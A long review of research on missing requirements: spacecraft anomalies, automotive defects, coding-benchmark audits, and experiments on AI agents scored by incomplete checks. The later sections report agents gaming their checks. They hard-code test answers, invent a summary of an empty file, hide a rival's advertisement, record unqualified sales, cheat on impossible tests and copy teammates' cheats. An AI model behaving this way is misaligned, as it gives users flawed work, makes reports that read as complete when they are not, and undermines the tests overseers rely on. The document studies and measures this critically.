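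The coding experiments by Liu, Trinh and Li measured how well agents guess missing requirements. Their hidden checks covered those requirements, so an agent that guessed wrongly got a lower score. Gaming requires a check that omits the requirement, so that violating it leaves the score unchanged or raises it. The failure rate of 72% or more in these tasks is therefore closer to a baseline for studying gaming than to an estimate of how often agents game their specifications. It indicates how often agents would miss such requirements with no incentive to do so, and a study of gaming would have to show that an incentive raises that rate.

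Some of the failures fit neither description. An agent is no longer guessing if it submits work after its own trial run has printed a violation, or after it has written that it is stuck. It also gained nothing by submitting in these tests, because the hidden checks would fail the work. It may have learned to submit in earlier training that rewarded finished work, but neither Liu's nor Trinh's experiments tested this.

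## Requirements found missing in testing, operation and audits

Experimenters choose which requirements to hide from an engineer or a model, but omissions in real projects are unplanned, and people discover them only when a test fails, a system surprises its operators or somebody rechecks the specification. A few organisations have recorded these discoveries in enough detail for researchers to count them.

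### Surprises on spacecraft

Staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs robotic space missions, write an anomaly report whenever a system does something they did not expect. The report also includes an analyst's explanation and the project's response. Unlike a defect report, it may describe software that behaved correctly but surprised someone whose expectation was wrong.

In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified two sets of these reports. One set contained 326 reports from tests of the software for the two Mars Exploration Rovers, before their launch in 2003. The other contained 189 reports from seven spacecraft already in flight, and included only those the projects had ranked as highly critical. Each researcher classified every report, and then they discussed their disagreements.

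In 65 of the test reports (20%) and 25 of the in-flight reports (13%), staff discovered a requirement or turned out to have misunderstood one.

| What the staff learned and what the project did | Testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement, added to the software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement, met by changing a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, explained in the documentation | 5 | 3 |
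| Misunderstood requirement, nothing changed | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 25 |

During the rover tests, for example, engineers discovered that one component had to wait at start-up until a motor finished its first move. They added this requirement to the onboard flight software.

Sometimes a project met a new requirement without changing the software. On one spacecraft, sending two streams of data at once caused a problem, so the project introduced a procedure for sending only one at a time. This avoids the cost and risk of changing flight software, but it works only if every operator follows the procedure. On a mission that takes seven years to reach Saturn, some of the people who know why a procedure exists will have left before the spacecraft arrives.

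In another in-flight case, the staff did not realise that an instrument had to be in a particular mode before they calibrated it. The constraint already existed, so the project only had to add it to a checklist.

A rover tester expected a component to reject commands it received while switched off, but the component carried them out when it restarted. The requirements specified this behaviour, so the project changed nothing. Lutz and Mikulski thought the behaviour was still worth documenting, because an operator could reasonably make the same assumption during the mission, with serious consequences.

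Only the new requirements were missing from the specifications. They account for 38 of the test reports (12%) and 18 of the in-flight reports (10%). In the remaining cases, the specification was correct and someone had a mistaken, unstated expectation.

*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) repeated the analysis with a larger set of 463 test reports from the same rovers. Of these, 80 (17%) involved a new or misunderstood requirement, and 46 of those 80 led to a new requirement in the software. The larger set apparently includes the smaller one, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one. The projects closed 67 reports in the smaller set without fixing anything, but only 64 in the larger set, which suggests that some reports changed category between the two analyses.

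### What testing finds and what flight finds

The requirements that emerged in rover testing mostly concerned interactions between software components or between software and hardware. Many were about timing or a component's starting state. For instance, engineers found that the software had to switch a reset driver back on during a reboot, and had to temporarily disable certain interfaces in one unusual situation. An engineer thinking about a single component has little reason to write down requirements like these.

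Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, found a similar pattern in errors that engineers had discovered while integrating and testing the software for two older spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The study covered 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to whatever had made that mistake likely.

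Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, and seldom within them. Software developers often had no document describing how the hardware would behave. Most other faults came from failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, the requirement was missing altogether. A common omission was a check that incoming data was reasonable.

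Spacecraft in flight had different problems. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, by Lutz and Mikulski, looked more closely at the 44 critical in-flight anomalies that were remedied in the flight software.

| Remedy | Anomalies |
|---|---|
| Correction to the code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Correction to the design | 9 |
| Correction of a faulty earlier patch | 2 |
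| Use of an existing emergency command | 1 |
| Fix not carried out | 1 |
| Not classified | 5 |

All 11 changes to requirements added something new rather than correcting a requirement that had been wrong. Seven of the 11 followed unusual events. On one spacecraft, both units of a redundant pair failed, which made the message queue overflow and the computer restart. Another spacecraft temporarily could not work out its position because of an unexpected cloud of debris.

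The other four new requirements compensated for hardware problems. One spacecraft had a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned, so the project added a function to the flight software to compensate. On another, an antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, and the software kept resetting components until engineers changed it to allow for the noise. These requirements are emergent because they did not exist until the hardware problems arose. Engineers also choose software fixes because they can update a spacecraft's software remotely but cannot send someone to repair its hardware. The number of new software requirements therefore partly reflects how much easier software is to change than the rest of the system.

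Lutz and Mikulski call the missing requirements "hard", meaning they involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances. They recommend thorough analysis of hazards and contingencies before launch, but find it difficult to see how changes to the requirements process could have prevented these cases.

Rare events can happen when people are not expecting trouble. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified 199 critical reports from the same seven spacecraft. About a third of the anomalies arose from a hardware failure, or occurred during a special procedure such as a calibration or during recovery from an earlier fault. Only 36 of the 199 (18%) occurred in a critical phase such as launch, landing or entry into orbit, so a team that anticipated every problem in those phases would still have missed most of the anomalies.

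The contrast between testing and flight is only suggestive, because the test reports come from one project and include minor surprises, whereas the in-flight reports come from seven projects and include only critical ones. This difference in selection could easily explain the difference between 20% and 13%.

### Five years of defects in a car part

In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski studied an ordinary commercial product that Bosch was developing, a converter that changes one direct-current voltage into another in a mild hybrid car. The final specification had about 2,000 system requirements, and the project recorded 588 defects in them over four and a half years. Reviewers found 509 while checking the requirements, and engineers found the other 79 later, mostly in design reviews and tests. The table also gives the average working time needed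 to fix a late defect and everything it had affected.

| Type of defect | Found in requirements review | Found later | Hours to fix if found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 12 |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 17 |
| Hard to modify | 72 | 3 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 11 |
| Hard to trace | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| Inconsistent with another requirement | 22 | 9 | 29 |
| Impossible to verify | 29 | 0 | – |
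| Not ranked by importance | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Incomplete requirements made up 26% of the defects and were the second most expensive type to fix late. Of the 154 incomplete requirements, 62 had omissions that a careful reader could see on the page. In 34 of these, the writer forgot to say which versions of the converter the requirement applied to. One such requirement was about a cooling fan that only some versions had. In another 18, nobody had entered a value for a named quantity. The other ten left something out of the description of the converter's states, such as a condition for moving from one state to another. A reviewer can't spot a wholly missing requirement in this way, because it leaves no visible gap in the document.

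Defects took longer to fix when engineers found them later. The average rose from about 3 hours in follow-up work on the requirements to 5 in design reviews, 20 in system tests and 23 in tests on the vehicle. This fits the common advice to find omissions early, but the figures may exaggerate the benefit, because the defects that survive until the vehicle test may be complicated ones that would have taken longer to fix at any stage. The longest fix took 86 hours and resolved a contradiction among 16 requirements about error signals, which were spread over several documents and which reviewers had not caught.

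An older study by Lauesen and Vinter found a much higher share of omissions. Langenfeld and colleagues report that about 60% of its requirements defects concerned demands that nobody had stated. Lauesen and Vinter used defect reports from the months after a product's release, whereas most of the Bosch defects came from people reading the specification. Readers can more easily see what is wrong with a sentence than notice that one is missing.

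Omissions made up 24% of the defects that Bosch found after the reviews, compared with 27% in the reviews. If the preceding explanation were complete, the later share should have been larger. However, the late defects are few, and none came from drivers, because production was still six months away. The classification is also only moderately reliable, as the researchers agreed on how to classify 75% of 16 randomly chosen reports.

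### Which omissions could have been found earlier

The spacecraft engineers could hardly have predicted the debris, but the Bosch team could have noticed that a requirement about a fan did not apply to a converter without one. *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, by Berry, Lucena and colleagues, proposes a general way to separate requirements that a team should find before writing any code from those that can wait.

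Berry and colleagues call a requirement *scope-determined* if at least one other requirement already in the project needs it to function correctly. Their example is a calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Division does not work properly without a check for division by zero, so the check became part of the job as soon as the customer asked for division, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Calculating powers would be a new feature that can go into a later version, because the four existing operations work without it.

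To find these requirements, analysts ask what each chosen feature needs, including what should happen in exceptional cases. They add the answers to the list and ask the same question about each addition, since an exception can have its own exceptions. They stop when a round produces nothing new. At the support desk, asking what must be true before the agent may close a ticket would have uncovered the requirement the manager left out.

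Berry and colleagues support the idea with cases that they or their students had already studied for other reasons. In one, a Canadian company bought another company and told its own developers to reproduce that company's main product. The original developers had all resigned and left no documentation. The entire specification was "Mimic this Webpage". The new product arrived six months late. Within three months, testers comparing it with the original had filed 681 tickets. An employee, Daniel Isaacs, examined the first 100 for his master's thesis and attributed 37 to missing requirements and 63 to programming errors.

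All 37 were discoverable in principle, because anyone could try out the original webpage. This case is unusual because most teams have no finished product to check for what they have forgotten. The tickets were also simply the first 100 in the list, and only Isaacs classified them.

Another student, Lihua Ou, built a drawing program and had to finish its user manual to her customer's satisfaction before she designed anything. She had planned two months for requirements but spent almost five, wrote 11 versions of the manual, and thought she was hopelessly behind. Design, coding and testing then took about four months instead of the planned seven, and she finished on time. During coding she found only minor omissions, all in how the program responded to input errors. Her customer was Berry, her supervisor, who had learned from earlier prototypes what he wanted, and a customer with vaguer ideas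 might have gained less from so many revisions.

The spacecraft reports show a difficulty with the proposal, because a requirement can be scope-determined and still be hard to foresee. A spacecraft has to know its position to do most of its other work, so a requirement to cope with drifting debris is scope-determined, but Lutz and Mikulski considered it very hard to foresee. Berry and colleagues say teams can discover such requirements if they spend enough time looking, though they admit their procedure still takes skill and luck. They have not yet tested whether projects that follow it do better than others.

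*Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) covers 47 incidents since 1962, mostly in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused or nearly caused serious harm. In 30% of them, the software lacked code that would have prevented the incident. This group includes missing requirements. Prokop also tried to judge what people could have foreseen, and found that 20% of the incidents arose from something nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort, such as poorly understood aerodynamics. Prokop describes this last judgement as highly subjective, which seems unavoidable, since almost anything looks foreseeable after an investigation has explained it.

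### Gaps that never enter a record

These percentages are shares of the problems that people reported. The 11 new software requirements on spacecraft in flight make up 25% of the critical anomalies with a remedy in the flight software, but 6% of all the critical anomalies in the set. Nobody knows what share they are of everything the software had to do, because nobody has a complete list. The Bosch project recorded about eight incomplete requirements for every 100 in its final specification, which is a fault rate among written requirements. Neither the spacecraft figures nor the Bosch figure includes requirements that nobody ever thought of.

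The number of problems recorded also depends on who keeps the record. The seven spacecraft had between 8 and 61 critical anomalies each, and two of them accounted for 120 of the 199. Lutz and Mikulski selected missions partly because their staff had filled in the database consistently, so the study leaves out projects with less careful records.

People sometimes have reasons not to record a missing requirement they find. At one company that Berry and colleagues describe, managers ended work on requirements on the scheduled date, whether or not it was finished. Programmers who then found something missing made up a requirement. At first they reported these changes, but their colleagues resented any addition to the requirements, so the programmers stopped reporting them. The written specification matched the code less and less, and anyone who later counted the reported changes would have wrongly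 concluded that the problem was shrinking.

An omission also has to cause something that people notice before it is recorded. Suppose the support agent's instruction has 20 gaps. Ten cause error messages, and the staff notice nine of those. The other ten cause the agent to close tickets too early, and the staff notice one. The company's records will contain ten gaps, nine of which cause error messages, although the two kinds are equally common.

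Ordinary testing doesn't correct this imbalance. Prokop points out that it is unclear how engineers could discover that something is missing if they test software only against its written requirements and existing code. Anomaly reports are better because staff file one whenever they are surprised, even if every test has passed and nothing was damaged. But someone still has to expect one thing and see another. The manager expects the number of open tickets to fall, so she has no reason to file a report when it does.

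### Audits of coding tasks

Benchmarks for coding agents avoid part of this problem because they contain a fixed number of tasks. An auditor can examine all of them, or a random sample, without waiting for something to go wrong.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. Each task gives the agent a real description of a fault or a wanted change in an open-source project. The agent edits the code and succeeds if the changed code passes tests it never sees. These tests come from the change that the project's developers eventually made. The developers had often discussed the issue further before writing the tests, so a test may enforce a decision that does not appear in the description.

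OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a review of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks by 93 professional programmers. They marked 38.3% of the tasks as seriously underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user reports that a function in a machine-learning library ignores one of its settings. To pass the tests, an agent must make the function display a warning that the setting is out of date, using the developers' exact wording. The task description doesn't mention the warning.

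Three programmers reviewed each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their three ratings, so the 38.3% is the share of descriptions to which at least one reviewer objected. The average reviewer could have objected to anywhere from 13% of the descriptions, if no two reviewers ever objected to the same one, to 38%, if all three always agreed. OpenAI accepted that this method would discard some good tasks because it wanted a set that nobody objected to. It removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks and selected 500 of the rest as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

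Even these 500 contained many faulty tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, and rejected programs that did the same work under another name.
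- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something extra that the description had left out. In one case the developers had fixed three faults at once. The description covered one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

Only the tasks with extra checks clearly involve a specification gap. The other two faults in the mathematics library were real, and its users needed them fixed. Nobody needed the function to be called "get_annotation", so in that task the test was wrong and the description was not missing a requirement. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of a missing requirement until somebody has asked whether anyone wanted what it checks.

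The 59.4% applies to tasks that were difficult for a strong model, and faulty tests are one cause of difficulty. That share amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed SWE-bench Verified separately and estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were invalid. Some of the difference probably comes from how strictly the reviewers judged, because Epoch AI notes that a looser standard would bring its estimate closer to 5%.

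GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such a setting, so its training data evidently included material about that version. Success on an underspecified task may therefore depend on an answer recalled from training, and is poor evidence that a model can work out what people have left unsaid.

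OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice later in 2026 after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space but the test expected two, so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

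"Underspecified prompts" in this audit and tests that check too much in the earlier one are the same problem. The tests check for a requirement that is missing from the prompt, and the benchmark's designers can fix this by either adding the requirement to the prompt or dropping the check.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks were broken, only 65.9% were sound, so at least 14% of the benchmark must have been broken tasks that these models passed. The models may have guessed or remembered what some of the tests checked for. Other tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

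Weak tests are the flaw that matters most for specification gaming, because they reward work that leaves out a requirement. The AI-assisted review identified them as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks and not the other 445. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was even less likely to find weak tests, since it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. If a task's tests had always passed incomplete work from o3, the task would have counted as solved and no engineer would have reviewed it.

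## Experiments on AI agents scored by incomplete checks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed that some tests accept work that is missing a requirement. To learn how an AI agent behaves under such tests, researchers give it a check they know is incomplete and withhold a fuller one. They can then count how often the agent passes only the incomplete check.

### Programs that edited code until the tests passed

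Software engineers ran into this problem before language models could write programs. In the early 2010s, several research groups built automatic repair systems. Each system took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It made small changes to the code, ran the tests after each one, and reported any change (a "patch") that made all the tests pass. The best known, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 faults in real software.

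*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems.

| System | Patches examined | Gave the right output on every test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches were counted as passing tests that they actually failed, because the testing setup accepted wrong results. For one image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

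Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program or leaving a function early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. One patch removed a faulty safety check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. To show how little passing the tests proved, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for at least as many faults as any of the three more elaborate systems.

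The tests had worked well enough for human developers, who wouldn't repair a feature by removing it, so nobody had needed to test that the feature still existed. The repair systems violated this implicit requirement without any understanding of what the tests were for. Specification gaming, judged by its outcome, requires only many attempts and a check that accepts some of the wrong ones.

Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. GenProg's small edits could rarely express a correct repair, so better tests eliminated the wrong patches without leading it to correct ones.

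*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, also 2015) measured the same problem on small programs from an introductory programming course. Each of six assignments had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and the other generated mostly by a tool from a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (called TrpAutoRepair in the study) used the instructor's tests to repair faulty student programs. The median patch from either system passed all of those tests but only 75% of the second set, which had been held out. Such patches *overfit*, meaning that they fit the tests used to produce them better than they fit the task. Fuller tests reduced the overfitting. But if a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break something than to fix the program.

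The students overfitted too. They could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. After each attempt they learned how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not what the tests were, and their grade depended on that number. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference on the held-out tests between the students' final programs and the automatic patches. The students were beginners writing programs of a couple of dozen lines, and some of their failures were surely ordinary mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only machines overfit to a visible score.

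### Visible tests of parts, hidden tests of the whole

Current coding agents can build a large system from a written description. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave them 30 such tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. Hidden tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test asks for all three in one query. The measure is

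$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each *s* is the share of tests that the finished program passes. Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap".

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores hardly distinguished the models, but the hidden scores did. Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest model had a gap.

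The gap also grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, the cutoff for the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Going from the smallest task to the largest would therefore add about 50 points. However, R² was only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. A small program can have more difficult interactions between its parts than a large one that divides neatly into pieces.

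The most blatant case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. The agent produced a table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, and its "compiler" looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

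More searching did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found something similar when agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, a piece ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the full training job. The gap between the success rates in isolation and in the full job grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Part of this gap may come from real improvements to single components that were too small to affect the whole job.

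### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap shows gaming because the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification. An agent that met the specification would indeed pass both sets, but ordinary mistakes also produce a gap. Suppose that each feature of a program works in 95% of cases and that failures are independent. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time and a test of three features only 86% (0.95³), so the gap is 9 points without any gaming. Features that work alone can also fail when combined, as in the spacecraft interface faults that Lutz studied.

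One of the study's own cases strengthens the objection. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision against an entirely different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had optimised this compiler for the visible tests, so gaming them could not have caused the gap.

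Almost all of the compiler's failures were on invalid C programs that it accepted instead of rejecting. Of the 299 hidden tests for this task, 61 check for such rejections, while the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and control flow. Rejecting an invalid program isn't a combination of those features. Zhao and colleagues defend the hidden tests as covering uses that the specification implies, which makes the requirement sound more like an implicit one than a stated one. A gap of zero between visible and hidden scores can also mislead, because some programs written for this task had no gap as a result of failing both sets of tests.

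Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not share the information they needed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers say that the agent that wrote it was not deliberately hacking, but the 65-point difference still counts towards the reward hacking gap.

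They also ran an experiment that helps to separate lack of incentive from lack of ability. They left the specification and hidden tests unchanged and added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents could combine the features but had lacked an incentive, the gap should shrink. It fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely moved for several other tasks. The agents on those other tasks probably couldn't combine the features. Even the database result is not decisive, because the new tests also gave the agent more information about what the users wanted. With only 11 hidden tests, the 26-point drop also amounts to about three tests.

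SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work, and that the overstatement can be greater on larger tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how often the score changes what an agent does.

### Eight chances to take a shortcut

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed eight settings in which a shortcut is easier to recognise. Besides the customer-service agent that can withhold its rating link from angry customers, they include an email assistant that can hide a message recommending a rival assistant, and a sales agent that can meet its quota only by recording a sale that does not qualify. In two settings, the model writes a program, and one of the tests has the wrong expected answer. In two others, it answers multiple-choice questions after learning that a bad answer will score well. The eighth is a data-entry task.

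In that task, the model must summarise three articles, each in its own file, and save the summaries, but one file is empty. The model knows that a script will check its work, and it can open the script, which is in the same folder. The script requires three entries of 200 to 500 characters and does not check their content. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the script, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The researchers count a run as gaming if the entries pass the script and the saved file does not mention that an article was missing.

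The requirement not to make up an article is implicit, because the instructions call for a summary of each file and don't mention empty ones. The invented summary passed, but a 200-character note explaining that the file was empty would also have passed, so the score did not favour invention over honesty. The model may have invented the summary partly because it tended to supply whatever a task called for.

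The customer-service and email settings isolate the incentive better. In the email setting, the model works as an email assistant. The researchers measure how often it hides a message that suggests replacing the email assistant, and how often it hides the same suggestion about a different assistant. Only the difference counts as gaming, so a model that hides all such advertisements equally often scores zero.

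All the leading models gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

To find out whether training contributes to this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models with downloadable weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning, which here mostly rewarded correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A rise of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which suggests that models carry over habits from the kind of task they trained on.

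Some of the increase reflects ability. Before the extra training, models had trouble making any progress on the data-entry task, and a model must be able to save a file before it can fill it with invented data. The researchers couldn't inspect the training, so they don't know whether it rewarded similar shortcuts or only made the models better at reasoning about how to score well. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered raised the rate slightly on average, but lowered it in at least one setting for every model.

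### What instructions can prevent

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the prompt. The first gave the model a way to decline. In the data-entry task, they told it to leave out any article it could not summarise. The rate of invented summaries then fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The script required exactly three entries, so a model that followed this instruction failed the check. Stating this requirement in the prompt was enough, even though following it lowered the score.

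Giving models a way to decline was less effective at reducing gaming in the two programming settings. Across all three settings where this was tested, gaming fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI, and stayed the same or rose slightly for the others.

The second remedy was to tell the model not to use the particular shortcut. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, gaming fell almost to zero. Under the ordinary prompt there, the agent was to "avoid" large discounts and a product about to be discontinued. The stricter prompt prohibited both outright. It also prohibited recording unconfirmed sales and other people's sales, which the ordinary prompt had left to common sense.

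These results suggest that some apparent gaming reflects uncertainty about what the user will tolerate. But the researchers could name each shortcut in their instructions because they had built it. They point out that a developer would not know all the possible exploits and so could not write such specific instructions. This is especially true of tacit requirements, which the developer cannot list even for an honest assistant.

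### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *SpecBench*, a low hidden score may come from gaming or from incompetence. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

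The main prompt instructed models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to adapt their code to it. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve several files of real software, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems. The models also had more tools for the SWE-bench tasks, including direct access to the test files.

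Some of the 76% may not be deliberate cheating. Many of the original SWE-bench tests already check for behaviour that the description omits, so a model might mistake the altered test for the real requirement. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified the wrong behaviour as keeping the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. GPT-5 also passed 54% of the tasks in the conflicting version, which leaves less room for misunderstanding because no sensible program would give two different answers for the same input.

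Stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, whereas they had smaller gaps on SpecBench. A stronger model can often close the gap on SpecBench by doing the honest work, but ImpossibleBench leaves no honest way to pass, so extra skill can only help a model cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, however, cheated less on ImpossibleBench than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks.

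The prompt's wording greatly affected how often the models cheated on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the conflicting problems with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest, while o3 still cheated on 33% with the strictest. One loose prompt asked the models to implement the description and leave the tests alone, without telling them to pass the tests, yet both cheated more than 85% of the time. They apparently treated passing the tests as the goal anyway. The prompt mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% with a strict prompt and 66% with a loose one.

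Zhong and colleagues also varied what the models could see and do. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, fair tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks but prevented only some of the cheating. An option to stop and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

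### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see what earlier agents did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which a total of 20,111 agents worked on short problems from ImpossibleBench. Every agent had instructions not to tailor its code to the tests and to report any task it could not complete. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

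When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before there was any earlier work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labels a submission as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents, 30 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when it was left out.

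This is close to an ideal test of whether a score influences behaviour, because the sentence changed only what would count as success. The two groups also differed in whether the agents worked in a team, but the 7% for agents working alone suggests that this mattered little.

Seeing a teammate succeed by cheating had a larger effect. Vaid showed agents a record of their teammates' submissions that contained zero, one or three accepted cheats.

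| Model | No cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat at all. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The copying has at least two possible explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it how to pass. The labels on a cheat affected how often agents copied it, which supports the first explanation. For example, when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still a large majority, which supports the second. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway.

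A third possibility is that agents took the accepted work as evidence of what the task really required. Vaid tested something close to this by adding to the record a note that the test was known to be faulty. Copying fell by about half for GPT-4.1 (from 86% to 44%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (from 61% to 32%). It fell only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the Luna agents, at least, were not confused about the requirement.

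Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents kept the share on the first problem to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better if it arrived before the system had accepted a cheat. When it arrived after that, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

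In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Vaid found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Each problem had one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages do not show how often outbreaks of cheating begin in ordinary use.

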